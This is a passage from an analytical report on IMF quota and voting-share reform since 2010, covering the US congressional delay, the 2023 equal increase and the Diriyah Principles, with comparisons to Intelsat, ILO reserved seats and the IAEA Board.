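| Germany | 6.11% | 5.59% | −0.52 |
| Belgium | 1.93% | 1.34% | −0.59 |
| Saudi Arabia | 2.93% | 2.10% | −0.83 |

China, India, Brazil and Russia would all now be among the ten largest members, and Canada and Saudi Arabia would drop out.

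The figure of six percentage points overstates what developing countries gained as a group. Their combined share rose by only 2.8 points, from 39.5 to 42.3 percent, because much of what the dynamic economies gained came from other developing countries. Saudi Arabia, Venezuela and Nigeria lost share, and Africa's total fell from 4.9 to 4.4 percent. The poorest members kept their share under a special protection.

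No country had to accept a smaller quota. Saudi Arabia's share of total quotas fell by more than a quarter, but its quota in SDR rose by about 43 percent. China's quota more than tripled.

By the IMF's own measure, the package closed about 56 percent of the gap between members' actual shares and those the quota formula gave them. The shares that took effect in 2016 were calculated from data that ended in 2008.

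Governors holding 95.32 percent of the votes supported the package, according to the IMF (2010), so some of the countries that stood to lose share must have voted for it.

### How one legislature could hold it up

The United States voted for the reform, but under US law the administration may not consent to a change in the US quota, or accept an amendment to the IMF's Articles, unless Congress authorises it.

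The 2010 package tied the quota increases to a treaty amendment creating an all-elected Board, so other members could not raise their quotas until Congress approved the amendment. The amendment needed the usual three fifths of members and 85 percent of votes, and the United States could block it with nearly 17 percent. The increases themselves needed only the consent of members holding 70 percent of quotas, and according to the IMF, members with 73.38 percent had consented by 10 September 2012.

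The amendment changed little for the United States, which has enough votes to elect its own director. It may have mattered more in Europe, because ending the right to appoint directors made it easier for countries there to combine their seats later. Still, this fairly minor change to how directors take office delayed the doubling of the Fund's permanent resources.

Members would have missed the 2012 target even if the United States had accepted the amendment. In September of that year, 105 members with 66.14 percent of the votes had accepted it. American acceptance would have brought the total to 106 members and about 83 percent, still seven members and two percentage points short. By January 2015, 146 members with 77.1 percent of the votes had accepted, according to the IMF's *Press Release No. 15/20* (2015), and American acceptance alone would have been enough to bring the amendment into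 force.

The link also protected the American veto. If every other member had moved to its new quota while the US kept its old one, the US share of quotas would have fallen from 17.7 percent to about 9.7 percent. The Congressional Research Service's *IMF Reforms* therefore called it extremely unlikely that any administration would accept the amendment without the quota increase.

### What Congress objected to

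The administration asked Congress to move about $63 billion from the US commitment to the New Arrangements to Borrow (NAB) into the US quota. This would roughly double the quota without increasing the total US commitment to the IMF. By December 2015 a stronger dollar had reduced the amount to $56.7 billion.

The transfer would still have somewhat reduced the United States' control. The IMF can draw on the NAB only after lenders holding 85 percent of its commitments agree to activate it, and the United States could block activation. Each activation lasts up to six months. But a simple majority of the Executive Board can approve loans from quota money. According to Inter Press Service, Republicans in the House of Representatives raised this point and worried that American money might be at risk if European borrowers defaulted.

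Moving money from the NAB to the quota could also require an appropriation if the Congressional Budget Office judged quota money to be riskier than NAB money. Since 1980 Congress had treated money for the IMF as an exchange of assets with no net cost. It changed the method in 2009 and had to set aside $5 billion against about $108 billion in new commitments.

Other opponents questioned whether the Fund needed larger quotas, since it could already borrow from its members and Europe was rich enough to handle its own debt crisis. In 2011 and 2012, members of both houses of Congress introduced bills to take back money approved for the IMF in 2009. Some critics also doubted that emerging economies supported the Fund's existing norms. Senator Rand Paul worried that Russia would gain votes, though its voting share was to rise by only 0.2 percentage points.

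### Four failed attempts

The administration did not formally request the reform in a budget until the one for the 2014 financial year, after the October 2012 target had passed. In March 2013 it asked Congress to include the measure in a bill to fund the government until September, according to Reuters' *Obama seeks authority for IMF voting reforms* (2013). Automatic spending cuts of $85 billion had begun days earlier. The Kyiv Post's *US Senate rebuffs Obama request to shift funds for IMF* reports that the Senate's appropriations committee rejected the request as too politically sensitive. The committee also wanted a bill that could pass the House. In January 2014 Congress left the measure out of another spending bill.

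Russia's occupation of Crimea in early 2014 gave the Obama administration a new argument for the reform, because the IMF was leading the economic rescue of Ukraine and a larger quota would let Ukraine borrow more. A Senate committee added the reform to a bill for about $1 billion in loan guarantees for Ukraine. The House had already passed its own Ukraine bill without the reform, and its speaker, John Boehner, said the IMF money "has nothing to do with Ukraine". That was an overstatement, but the reform would have met only a small part of Ukraine's needs. Time reported that it would let Ukraine borrow about $1.6 billion from the IMF's emergency fund, up from $1 billion, when Ukraine's leaders were seeking $15 billion.

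House Republicans then offered to accept the IMF changes if the administration put a one-year hold on a tax rule about political activity by non-profit groups, a Republican aide said in the Northwest Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *Won't let GOP link Ukraine aid, IRS rules, Reid says* (2014). Harry Reid, the Senate's Democratic majority leader, refused. Two senior House Democrats urged the Senate to drop the IMF provision so that the rest of the bill could pass. Reid dropped it on 25 March, saying that "the main thing is to get the aid now", according to HuffPost (2014).

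The US Congress again did not approve the reform at the end of 2014. Christine Lagarde, the IMF's managing director, said the Fund would now discuss alternatives. Edwin Truman, a former official at the US Treasury and Federal Reserve, counted four failed attempts to win approval in *What Next for the IMF?* (2015) and warned that the delay might be indefinite.

### What other members did while they waited

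The IMF's Executive Board repeatedly extended the deadline for members to consent to their new quotas, usually by six months. When the Board considered another extension in December 2015, 21 members had still not consented, according to the IMF's *Extension of the Period for Consent to Increase Quotas* (2015). Members also postponed the next general review, at first to avoid interfering with ratification. They moved its deadline from January 2014 to January 2015 and then to December 2015, and missed all three deadlines.

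The promise about European seats needed no treaty change, so it moved faster. In November 2012 Belgium and the Netherlands merged their seats. Austria took the seat Belgium had vacated and reportedly planned to share it in rotation with Turkey, the Czech Republic and Hungary.

Meanwhile, the Fund relied on borrowed money. By December 2015 quotas supplied about $331 billion of its $1.23 trillion in resources, according to the Congressional Research Service's *IMF Quota and Governance Reforms* (2015). Another $514 billion came from the New Arrangements to Borrow (NAB) and $382 billion from agreements with individual countries. These loans let the IMF act in a crisis but did not give the lenders larger quotas. They also gave opponents in Congress a reason to argue that the Fund could manage without the reform.

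By spring 2014 other governments were losing patience. The committee of ministers that guides the Fund had previously avoided naming the United States, but it now urged the country to ratify the reform, according to the Bretton Woods Project's *Developing countries seek new path for Fund governance reform* (2014). The ministers said they would ask for other options if nothing had changed by the end of the year. A Group of 20 official told Kelly (*Reforms to IMF hit serious deadlock*, 2014) that there was no plan B. Most countries had already ratified the package, the official said, and nobody would want to repeat the process if members took it apart.

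The alternatives were subject to the same 85 percent rule. One was to separate the quota increases from the amendment. Torres and Paulo Nogueira Batista, then an IMF executive director, argued in *How to reform the IMF now* that the link had never been necessary. The governors could remove it with 85 percent of the votes, which would require the US administration's support but not a law from Congress. Countries that were ready could then pay for their new quotas at once.

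Under Torres and Batista's plan, the US share would have dropped below 15 percent until Congress acted, so the United States would have lost its formal veto over decisions requiring 85 percent. To make up for this, the governors would have promised not to consider any such decision without American consent. The United States would have kept its veto in practice, but the veto would have rested on other members' promise until Congress restored it. Torres and Batista expected this to encourage ratification, since delay had previously had little consequence for Congress. It also made the plan hard for an administration to accept, because the administration would have had to vote for the plan and then defend the loss of the formal veto to Congress. The IMF did not adopt the plan.

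A more modest option was to raise quotas only for the most underrepresented countries, as members had done in 2008. The Bretton Woods Project's *Developing countries seek to bypass stalled IMF and World Bank reform* (2015) reports that India's executive director, Rakesh Mohan, said in September 2015 that support for this option was growing, and that the director for Brazil thought it was the probable outcome.

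Special increases for selected countries would also have reduced the US share, but members could have kept them small enough to preserve the US veto. The United States held 16.74 percent of the votes, so it could have kept its veto with no increase in its own quota as long as total quotas grew by no more than about 11 percent. Giving China all of the share it gained in the 2010 package would have required total quotas to grow by only about 2.6 percent. However, such small increases would have done little for the IMF's finances, and countries that were not selected would have lost share without getting the rest of the package.

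Truman considered four options: waiting for Congress, negotiating a larger package that Congress would still have to approve, bypassing Congress at the risk of ending the US veto, or creating a new structure that might exclude the United States. By then, large emerging economies were setting up their own lending institutions, partly because of the deadlock.

In January 2015 the IMF's Executive Board proposed that members agree on interim steps by 30 June. In June it said it needed more time to build a consensus (IMF, *Press Release No. 15/273*, 2015) and gave itself until mid-December. It had not settled on a plan when Congress approved the original package.

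### The bargain of December 2015

Congress passed the reform as part of a $1.1 trillion spending law for the whole government. The House approved the law by 316 votes to 113 and the Senate by 65 to 33, according to the Bretton Woods Committee (2015). These votes are weak evidence of how much members supported the IMF, because voting no meant rejecting the entire budget.

Under conditions set by Congress, the Treasury had to certify that it had taken "all necessary steps" to seek an end to the IMF's "systemic exemption" before any money could move from the NAB to the quota. The Fund had introduced this exemption in 2010 so that it could lend to Greece. It allowed very large loans to a country that might be unable to repay its debts, if refusing to lend could destabilise other economies. The Congressional Research Service thought that recent loans to Greece, Portugal and Ireland would probably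 not have been justified without it. The IMF's Board removed the exemption in January 2016, shortly before the reform took effect.

The law also ended the remaining US commitment to the NAB in December 2022 unless Congress renewed it. It required the American executive director to consult Congress before approving large loans, and the Treasury to provide an analysis of whether the borrower could sustain its debt. It called for further reports on the Fund's lending, its monitoring of economies and its transparency.

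*IMF Reform Moves Forward*, by Robert Kahn, an economist at the Council on Foreign Relations, credits the economist John Taylor with the idea of approving the quota reform in exchange for ending the exemption. Kahn had supported the exemption but considered its loss a minor concession for the reform. IMF staff had already wanted to remove it, and many other members seem to have agreed. Congress was therefore not forcing an unpopular policy on the Fund, but it did obtain a change in the lending rules for every member in exchange for accepting a package that the US government had helped design.

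Other members' talk of going ahead without the United States may have put some pressure on Congress. Jacob Funk Kirkegaard, an economist at the Peterson Institute, read the directors' statements that September as a signal that the world was ready to do so. The law passed three days after the Board's latest deadline, but the timing is weak evidence of pressure because Congress often settles the annual budget in December. Similar warnings had not persuaded Congress the year before.

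### Was the United States protecting its votes?

The reform reduced the US voting share from 16.73 to 16.48 percent, and the United States kept its veto. If Congress resisted the reform for years to protect American voting power, the loss it was trying to prevent was very small.

Some members of Congress cared about voting power, and Treasury officials expected them to. Truman (2024), in *Special Drawing Rights Reconsidered*, recalls arguing inside the US government for more than a decade against making the veto the main talking point when asking Congress for IMF money. A few conservatives opposed the 2010 package because they thought it would weaken American authority at the Fund. But the conditions Congress obtained in 2015 all concerned lending, money and oversight, and none restored any of the lost US share or changed what China and the others would gain.

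Budget politics explains more of the timing. The first request came during automatic spending cuts, and every attempt depended on a larger bill that Congress was under pressure to pass. House Republicans offered to accept the reform in exchange for a delay to an unrelated tax rule, so they probably did not see the reform as a serious threat to American power.

Distrust of the Fund is the explanation that best fits the final bargain. The 2011 and 2012 attempts to take back money grew out of concern about loans to Europe, and the exemption that Congress targeted in 2015 had made some of those loans possible. But distrust alone does not explain why approval took so long, because Congress could have demanded the same conditions earlier. The Center for Global Development's *For the IMF Package in the Omnibus Budget, a Sigh of Relief* (2015) blames indifference and says the administration and Congress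 needed to talk to each other more. This seems right for many legislators, who had little to gain from supporting the IMF and faced no obvious consequences for leaving the reform until the next budget.

Protecting the US veto better explains why other members could not bypass Congress. The Obama administration wanted the reform, but separating the quota increases from the amendment would have left the US veto dependent on a promise. The countries with the most to lose from the new shares, such as Belgium and Saudi Arabia, did not have to oppose them. They kept their larger shares for three years past the target date while Congress took the blame.

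## Has the IMF been able to move voting shares since 2016?

IMF members have not agreed to redistribute any votes since the 2010 package took effect in January 2016. The 15th general review of quotas ended in 2020 with no increase. The 16th ended in December 2023 with a proposal to raise every quota by 50 percent, which would leave all shares unchanged. By October 2026 the United States had not consented to the increase.

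Finance ministers met in Bangkok that month and again asked governments to finish approving the increase, according to TMTPost's *中国人民银行行长潘功胜出席第54届国际货币与金融委员会会议*. All members agreed to the wording of the ministers' statement (Lawder, 2026, *IMF members call for more support amid war shocks, 'advanced intelligence' risks*), so the United States joined a request that applied mainly to itself.

### The 15th review

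Members closed the delayed 15th review in February 2020 without changing any quota. The United States had opposed an increase, arguing that the Fund already had enough money. The Articles allow this outcome because they require a review at least every five years but let the governors decide whether any adjustment is appropriate.

Instead of raising quotas, members doubled the New Arrangements to Borrow (NAB) and planned a new round of loans from individual countries. Congress approved the American part of the NAB increase in March 2020, in its pandemic relief law. The Fund could then lend more, but the countries supplying the money gained no votes. Japan, for example, provides 18.39 percent of the NAB and has 6.47 percent of quotas, according to an IMF staff paper.

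### Why an equal increase moves no votes

A member's quota share is its quota (q) divided by the total of all quotas (Q). A 50 percent increase for everyone multiplies both numbers by 1.5, so the share stays the same:

1.5q ÷ 1.5Q = q ÷ Q

The US quota would rise from SDR 82,994 million to SDR 124,491 million, and total quotas would rise from SDR 476,372 million to SDR 714,558 million. The US share of the total would stay at 17.42 percent.

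Voting shares would not change either, because basic votes are a fixed percentage of the total and would also grow by half. Ethiopia has 4,459 votes, or 0.09 percent of the total, according to *IMF Gives Ethiopia and Other Members Until November* (Yaregal, 2026). After the increase it would have about 6,688 votes, still 0.09 percent. Its credit line would grow, however, from about SDR 1.8 billion to SDR 2.7 billion if the Fund kept its normal limit of six times quota.

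Members could instead have distributed the whole 50 percent by the 2008 formula. The last column of the table shows the result, based on the calculated shares given earlier.

| Member | Quota share now | After the equal increase | If members had used the formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 17.43% | 17.43% | 16.55% |
| China | 6.40% | 6.40% | 9.14% |
| France | 4.23% | 4.23% | 3.80% |
| India | 2.75% | 2.75% | 3.05% |

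China would have gained 2.7 percentage points, slightly more than it gained in 2010. The US voting share would have fallen to about 15.7 percent, still enough for a veto, so protecting the veto cannot by itself explain why members chose an equal increase. They also disagreed about the formula, and an equal increase let them strengthen the Fund's finances without settling that dispute. But a large increase is the easiest occasion for moving shares, and members used this one up without moving any. Bretton Woods Project's *Spring Meetings 2026 wrap up* (2026) similarly criticizes members for departing from the formula altogether.

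### The missing consents

The increase takes effect only when members holding 85 percent of total quotas, as they stood on 7 November 2023, have consented in writing. By 29 October 2025, 132 members holding 72.78 percent had done so, according to the IMF staff paper. They included China, Russia, Iran, Ukraine, Japan and most of Europe. The United States, Italy and Mexico were among the 59 that had not consented.

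The US share was 17.43 percent, so even if every other member had consented, their combined 82.57 percent would have been about 2.4 points short. US consent alone would have raised the total from 72.78 to 90.21 percent and met the condition.

The larger quotas also depend on members reducing their NAB commitments in return, which lenders with 90 percent of those commitments must approve. By the same date, 38 of the 40 lenders, with 83.90 percent of commitments, had agreed. The United States and Finland had not.

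Unlike the 2010 package, this one does not depend on a treaty amendment. Its higher consent threshold prevents the United States from losing its veto by withholding consent while other members' quotas rise. With the 70 percent threshold of 2010 and no condition on the NAB, the increase could have taken effect by October 2025 without US consent. If every other quota had then risen by half while the American one stayed the same, the US quota share would have dropped to about 12.3 percent, too little for a veto.

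As in 2010, the US administration supports the package but needs Congress to pass a law. Lawder reported in April 2026 that a spending bill passed in early March left out the increase, and that the request had reappeared "deep within an appendix" of the president's budget for the 2027 financial year. The increase would require no budgetary outlay, because it would mostly move American money from the NAB to the quota. In October Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was still working to get approval, according to *Bessent Urges IMF and World Bank to Refocus on Core Missions* (2026).

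The original deadline for consents was 15 November 2024. The Executive Board has extended it by six months at a time, most recently in May 2026, according to the IMF.

| Board decision | New deadline |
|---|---|
| 8 November 2024 | 15 May 2025 |
| 9 May 2025 | 15 November 2025 |
| 7 November 2025 | 15 May 2026 |
| 8 May 2026 | 15 November 2026 |

The Board probably granted a fifth extension in November 2026, since it had extended each earlier deadline about a week before it passed, but this was still unconfirmed in early December. The IMF can take months to publish such decisions; its paper on the first extension came out in March 2025.

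An extension needs only a majority of the votes cast, and the Board usually approves it without a meeting unless a director objects. The same decisions extend the deadline for the 2010 increases, which two members had still not consented to in October 2025.

These extensions stop the package from lapsing but put little pressure on Congress. The Fund's loans from individual countries might eventually add some. Lenders have extended most of these loans until the quota increase takes effect, but of the 36 lenders that had agreed to do this by October 2025, 29 set a final date of 31 December 2027. If Congress has not acted by then, the Fund will have to replace that money or accept a smaller lending capacity. Fear of a shortage could help persuade Congress to approve the equal increase, but that would not change any country's share.

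### From a June 2025 deadline to the Diriyah Principles

The 2023 agreement came with a promise to members that wanted more votes. By June 2025, the Board was to develop possible approaches to realignment, including a new quota formula, for use in the 17th review. The International Monetary and Financial Committee (IMFC), the ministers' committee that guides the Fund, repeated the promise in its October 2024 statement (IMF, 2024).

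In April 2025, two months before the deadline, ministers replaced this task with an easier one. In the Diriyah Declaration, they agreed to proceed in stages and asked the Board to begin with general principles. The new target date was the April 2026 spring meetings. The G-24 (2025), a group of developing countries that coordinates positions on monetary issues, noted the delay and supported the Declaration.

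The Board took up the Diriyah Guiding Principles on 6 April 2026, and the ministers endorsed them on 17 April. Members met the second deadline, but the first was for approaches to realignment, which the Principles do not contain.

Even this much agreement was not easy to reach. According to the Bretton Woods Project's *IMFC chair's summary analysis Spring Meetings 2026* (2026), the April meeting was the eighth at which ministers failed to issue a joint communiqué, because of growing rivalry between large shareholders. They did agree on the section about quotas, which the chair published in his own statement.

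### What the Principles would permit

The fifth of the eight Principles is the most important for voting shares. It provides that members should change quota shares in a "regular and timely manner", guided by a formula, to better reflect their positions in the world economy and reduce "representation gaps". A government that wants realignment can cite this wording against another increase that leaves every share unchanged. The eighth, under which all members should implement agreed reforms in a timely manner, supports complaints about the American delay.

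Under the same fifth Principle, members should avoid "excessive change" in any country's share in a single review, whether up or down. There is a reasonable case for this limit, since a country facing a large loss might refuse to support any agreement, and economic data can change a lot between reviews. But the limit matters most for China, which has by far the largest gap to close.

The Principles do not define "excessive". Suppose members capped China's gain in each review at 2.4 points, the amount it gained in 2010, and its calculated share stayed 8.21 points above its current actual share. China would need four reviews to close the gap. If the 17th review finished in December 2028, when the five-year interval ends, and the others followed every five years, China would reach its calculated share in 2043. With a cap of one point, it would need nine reviews and reach that share in 2068.

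Other phrases leave room for argument about who deserves a larger share. Members may consider the formula "in conjunction with other considerations", which the text does not list. The preamble mentions voluntary financial contributions, and the second Principle links representation to effective support for the Fund. Japan could cite its large NAB commitment under this wording, and European lenders could cite theirs. China, which provides 8.70 percent of the NAB, could do the same, but it would gain less from a general reward for lenders than from following the formula.

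The sixth Principle takes the 2025 Executive Board as a starting point for any change in the Board's size or composition. Sub-Saharan African countries had gained a third seat on the Board in November 2024, which improved representation without changing voting shares. The Principle's wording helps protect that seat and gives similar protection to the European seats.

The Principles contain no target for any country's share, no weights for a new formula, no date for agreeing on one and no consequence for missing a deadline. This may be why members could agree on them, since a government can endorse both "timely" and "gradual" reform and decide later which matters more.

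### What members want from the 17th review

The Bretton Woods Project argues that members cannot conclude the 17th review until Congress approves the money for the 16th. They can negotiate in the meantime, and in 2026 China pressed hardest for a schedule. At the Bangkok meeting, its central bank governor, Pan Gongsheng, called for a meaningful adjustment of shares and rapid agreement on a new formula, with a clear timetable and roadmap. The existing formula would more than double China's share if applied in full, but China presumably wants to replace it because it does not expect the other members to do so.

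BRICS, a group of large emerging economies that includes China, India, Brazil, Russia and South Africa, set out a joint position in Rio de Janeiro in July 2025. It wants a realignment of voting shares to increase the share of developing countries as a whole without reducing the share of any of them. This would rule out a repeat of 2010, when Nigeria and others lost share, and advanced economies would have to give up all the share that China and others gained.

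Low-income countries have a different concern, because the present formula would reduce the combined share of the poorest quarter of members. The Principles protect the poorest members' quota shares, which could prevent losses but would not increase those shares. The G-24 (2026) insisted in April that greater voice must be the fundamental goal of quota reform. But the group includes India and Brazil as well as poor countries, and a reform that satisfied its largest members might leave its smallest with the votes they have now.

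European governments endorsed the Principles along with all other members, and Germany, France and the United Kingdom have consented to the 2023 increase. Gradual change suits members such as France, whose share is above its calculated level. European governments have long defended the formula's openness variable and are likely to resist a formula based mainly on GDP, though France and Germany might more readily accept small losses spread over several reviews.

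The American position would be the hardest to reconcile with early realignment. In April, Bessent (2026), in *Statement by Mr. Bessent*, accepted that shares should reflect members' positions in the world economy, but insisted on a new formula before any realignment and gave no details of it. The formula could favour the United States if it gave more weight to GDP at market exchange rates, and China if it gave more to purchasing power. The two governments' shared support for a new formula is therefore weak evidence that they could agree on one.

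Bessent also wants future quota reviews to be based on the Fund's need for resources. In October he cited the Principles in support of this and argued that the Fund has enough resources. His reading of the Principles is narrow, because the fifth describes reviews as an opportunity to examine both the Fund's resources and the distribution of shares, and does not make one depend on the other.

Bessent's reading matters because shares can usually move only when total quotas grow. If quotas grew only when the Fund needed more money, realignment would have to wait until then too. Members could avoid the wait by converting more borrowed money into quotas, as the 2023 package does, but with most of the increase going to China and other underrepresented countries. This would change the shares while keeping the Fund's lending capacity about the same, though it would still need American approval.

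## When have founding members given up voting share?

The United States had about 60 percent of the votes when it founded Intelsat, the organisation that ran the first global network of communications satellites. Less than nine years later, a new agreement capped the US share at 40 percent. The International Labour Organization (ILO) and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) reserve seats for countries that meet a criterion rather than for named countries, and some holders have lost their seats to others. The World Bank, which has nearly the same members as the IMF, has at times moved voting shares sooner than the IMF has.

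### Intelsat's interim agreement

In the early 1960s the United States was behind the Soviet Union in the space race but ahead in communications satellites. In 1962 Congress set up a private company, the Communications Satellite Corporation (COMSAT), to build a global satellite system with other countries. Two years later the United States, several European countries, Canada, Japan and Australia signed an interim agreement creating Intelsat. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) describes Intelsat's early history.

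Each member had a quota, which set its votes and its share of the costs and the satellites. The founders based quotas on expected use of the system, estimated from international telephone traffic. They also counted domestic calls of more than 2,000 kilometres, which raised the American figure because of places like Hawaii and Puerto Rico.

Countries that joined later could receive at most 17 percent of the votes between them, and every founder's quota would shrink in proportion. Each founder would therefore always keep at least 83 percent of its original share. Forethought puts the US share at 60.1 percent at the start and never less than 50.5 percent afterwards. The first figure is probably a slip for 61 percent, the quota usually given for COMSAT, because 83 percent of 60.1 is only 49.9, while 83 percent of 61 is 50.6.

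A country with more than half the votes would normally win every ballot, so the other founders asked for safeguards. The treaty, published by the UK Foreign Office as *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (1966), lists fourteen kinds of decision that needed 12.5 percentage points more of the vote than the largest member held. They included budgets, the type of satellite and the quotas of new members.

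At the start, decisions on these matters required 73.5 percent of the vote. The other members together had only 39 percent, so they could decide nothing without the United States. The United States had 61 percent and needed another 12.5 points. Canada, Japan and Australia could supply only 8.5, so it had to win over at least one European government. For certain decisions about the first satellites, the required margin dropped from 12.5 points to 8.5 if members had not agreed within 60 days. Europe could therefore delay those decisions but not stop them, because the United States could then get enough votes from Canada, Japan and Australia.

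The agreement was also temporary. Intelsat's governing committee had to report on permanent arrangements by 1 January 1969, and the US government had to call a conference within three months of receiving the report. Members were to aim for a new agreement by the start of 1970. The new agreement had to be open to all members of the International Telecommunication Union, protect existing investments and give every party a chance to influence general policy.

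However, the interim agreement did not require any member to accept fewer votes. The committee even had to consider making the interim arrangements permanent. The agreement's last article kept them in force until a replacement took effect, so the default favoured the United States.

### Why the United States accepted a smaller share

The committee reported in December 1968, and the first conference opened in February 1969. Negotiators needed two more conferences and a compromise proposed by Japan and Australia before they agreed on a text in May 1971. It took effect in February 1973, three years after the target date.

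The new agreement capped the US share at 40 percent, however much the country used the system. COMSAT would hand over management by 1979. Members could set up regional satellite systems, which the interim agreement had not allowed, and they gained an assembly in which each country had one vote.

The United States also lost its veto on the board that ran the organisation. Major decisions there normally needed governors with two thirds of the votes, so a member with 40 percent could block them. But a decision could also pass if all but three governors supported it, regardless of voting share, so no country could block one alone.

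According to Forethought, American officials made the original promise mainly because they valued speed and early control more than long-term influence. They wanted a quick success in the space race. They also wanted to act before the telephone company AT&T built its own network, which would have served mainly rich countries, and before new transatlantic cables made satellites less profitable.

The most important decision was what kind of satellite to use. AT&T was working on satellites in medium orbits, which needed expensive ground stations. The government preferred satellites that stay above one point on the equator, because poorer countries could afford the ground stations for them. By 1969 Intelsat had reached every inhabited continent with this design. American negotiators had expected from the start that their technical lead would shrink, and tried to make the interim period last as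 long as possible.

This explains why the United States made the promise but not why it kept it. The new agreement could take effect only if countries with two thirds of the interim quotas joined, so the United States could have refused to join and kept its majority. European governments had little to threaten it with. They had considered building a rival system in 1964 but found that they lacked the technology, and Intelsat kept a near-monopoly on international satellite communication for more than a decade.

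The most likely reason the United States gave up its majority is that refusing would have damaged Intelsat's political purpose. It had created Intelsat to win goodwill in competition with the Soviet Union, especially in developing countries. It also needed other countries to build ground stations and to agree on radio frequencies, which an international body allocated by one vote per country. An open-ended American majority would have been hard to reconcile with these aims. This is an inference from the aims of 1964, and there may have been other reasons by 1971.

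### Intelsat after 1973

The cap soon mattered less than a rule that set each member's share by its actual use of the satellites and recalculated it regularly. As other countries' traffic grew, the US share fell to roughly a quarter in the early 1980s and a fifth by the late 1990s. Nobody had to reopen the treaty or ask Congress to approve each reduction.

Intelsat meanwhile lost its monopoly. The Soviet Union launched a rival, Intersputnik, in 1971, but it stayed small. More serious competition came from national satellite systems in the 1970s, regional ones such as Eutelsat and Arabsat in the 1980s, and fibre-optic cables in the 1990s. Competition forced prices down, and with the Cold War over, the United States had less interest in using satellites to win influence. Members privatised the organisation in 2001.

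Forethought attributes the privatisation to competition and the end of the Cold War, not to the division of votes. Intelsat therefore shows that a founder can give up a majority without wrecking the organisation, which operated for another 28 years. It is weaker evidence about an institution whose founder expects its lead to grow, because the American negotiators in 1964 expected the votes they gave up to become harder to defend anyway.

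### Seats for the leading industrial states

The ILO, founded in 1919 to set labour standards, has a Governing Body made up of government, employer and worker representatives. Its founding text gave eight of the twelve government seats to the members "of the chief industrial importance" (US State Department, *Chapter I.—Organisation (Art. 387 to 399)*). Britain had wanted to reserve seats for the main victors of the First World War. Belgium's representative objected that winning a war did not qualify a country to regulate labour, according to Gidney's *The Development Dichotomy*.

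A committee of experts chose seven measures of industrial importance. Four measured size: the number of industrial workers, the horsepower used in industry, the size of the merchant fleet and the length of the railways. The other three were ratios, such as horsepower per head, and favoured small, highly developed countries. On each measure the leading country received 100 points and the others scored in proportion. All the size measures except railway length counted double.

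The first list was the United States, Britain, France, Italy, Japan, Germany, Belgium and Switzerland. India, then under British rule, protested that the ratios were unfair to large, poor economies. Its delegates described an imaginary state, small enough to fit in a garden in Geneva, where one person in two worked in industry. They calculated that the committee's method would rank it fourth in the world.

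In later figures that left out the United States, India scored 252 points and Switzerland 214. The three ratios accounted for 14 of India's points and 176 of Switzerland's. A different method, which added up each country's rank on every measure, put India eleventh on the same data. The choice of method therefore decided whether India received a seat, much as the choice of GDP measure affects a country's calculated share at the IMF.

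The Council of the League of Nations settled the dispute in September 1922 by giving seats to India and Canada and removing Switzerland and Denmark. Politics influenced the decision as well as statistics. India's delegation, which a British minister had appointed, privately threatened to withhold money from the League, and Britain backed India's claim in the Council. The French representative conceded that an ordinary person would consider India a greater industrial state than Sweden.

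Switzerland argued against the change but could not veto it. Under the founding rules, the League Council settled disputes over the list, and a country could be removed without its consent. A month later the ILO's conference considered cutting the eight reserved seats to six, which would have excluded India and Canada again. It voted 62 to 8 to keep all eight.

The holders of these seats kept changing. A 1944 list held by the National Library of New Zealand includes China and the Netherlands, and no longer includes Germany, Italy or Japan. In 1948 Brazil replaced the Netherlands, according to another document in the same library. By 1962 there were ten seats, one of them Canada's, according to Statistics Canada. The ten holders are now Brazil, China, France, Germany, India, Italy, Japan, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States.

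Gidney reports that the ILO has used GDP at market exchange rates as its criterion since 1983. But the list does not update automatically. In spring 2026 the Governing Body agreed to determine the ten again and scheduled the decision for November, according to the ILO's *Report of the Chairperson of the Governing Body for the period 2025–26* (2026).

### The ILO amendment of 1986

Replacing a country that holds a reserved seat on the ILO's Governing Body is much easier than abolishing the reserved seats. In April 1977, as developing countries pressed for more places, the UK Department of Employment (1977) set out three options for Britain. They were to hold its position, "making full use of the entrenched clauses" of the ILO's constitution, to let Europe lose seats, or to enlarge the Governing Body so that Europe could keep them.

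In 1986 the ILO's conference adopted an amendment that would abolish the reserved seats and make every government stand for election. Two thirds of the members must ratify it, including five of the ten that hold reserved seats, so any six holders can block it together but no single holder can. By 2021 more than a hundred members had ratified it, but only two of the ten holders, India and Italy, had done so. The amendment had still not taken effect in spring 2026.

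A 1997 amendment, which let the ILO repeal outdated conventions, needed the same majorities as the 1986 text. The ILO's *Instrument for the Amendment of the Constitution of the International Labour Organisation* (1997) gives an early count of 73 of the 117 ratifications then required. Six of the ten seat holders had already ratified, so the amendment needed only more ordinary members to ratify. It took effect in October 2015, according to ILO (2023). The holders were evidently willing to ratify an amendment that didn't affect their seats, which suggests that their reluctance to ratify the 1986 text has more to do with those seats than with slow parliaments.

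The reserved seats are a clearer case of entrenchment, as defined here, than the Security Council's. A large majority has agreed on a plan, and the countries that have yet to consent are mainly those that would lose by it. One could still argue that the reasons for the seats still apply, because the list follows GDP and its members still have large economies.

### Seats for the most advanced nuclear states

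The IAEA promotes peaceful uses of nuclear energy and checks that countries do not divert nuclear material to weapons. According to NTI's *International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) Board of Governors* (2024), the outgoing Board designates 13 of the Board's 35 members each year. It picks the ten members most advanced in nuclear technology, then adds the most advanced country in any region not represented among the ten. The other 22 members are elected.

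A designated member therefore has no permanent right to its seat, although the Board usually chooses the same countries again. In 1977 the Board designated Egypt instead of South Africa as the most advanced country in Africa. South Africa had the larger nuclear industry, so opposition to apartheid explains the decision better than the criterion does. South Africa returned to the Board after apartheid ended. If a criterion leaves room for judgement, members can use it to remove a government they object to, as well as one that has fallen behind.

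Members have more often added seats than taken them away. *A Long and Tiresome Journey* (Mayhew, 2026), a history of the negotiations over the composition of the International Atomic Energy Agency's Board, puts its original size at 23 members. After China joined the agency in 1984, members agreed to raise the number of places for the most advanced states from nine to ten, so no existing holder had to give up its place.

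In 1999 they approved another enlargement, from 35 seats to 43. Two thirds of all members must accept it. IAEA (2025) counted 68 acceptances by June 2025, when 120 were needed. The Dutch government's Treaty Database has since added Niger and Senegal (*Amendment to article VI, paragraph A, of the Statute*), which would bring the total to 70. If acceptances continued at the average rate since 1999, about 2.6 a year, the amendment would reach 120 in about 2045.

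Even then, members would have to agree on a list assigning every country to a region, according to the IAEA's *What you need to know about the Amendment to Article VI*. Israel's place on the list is disputed.

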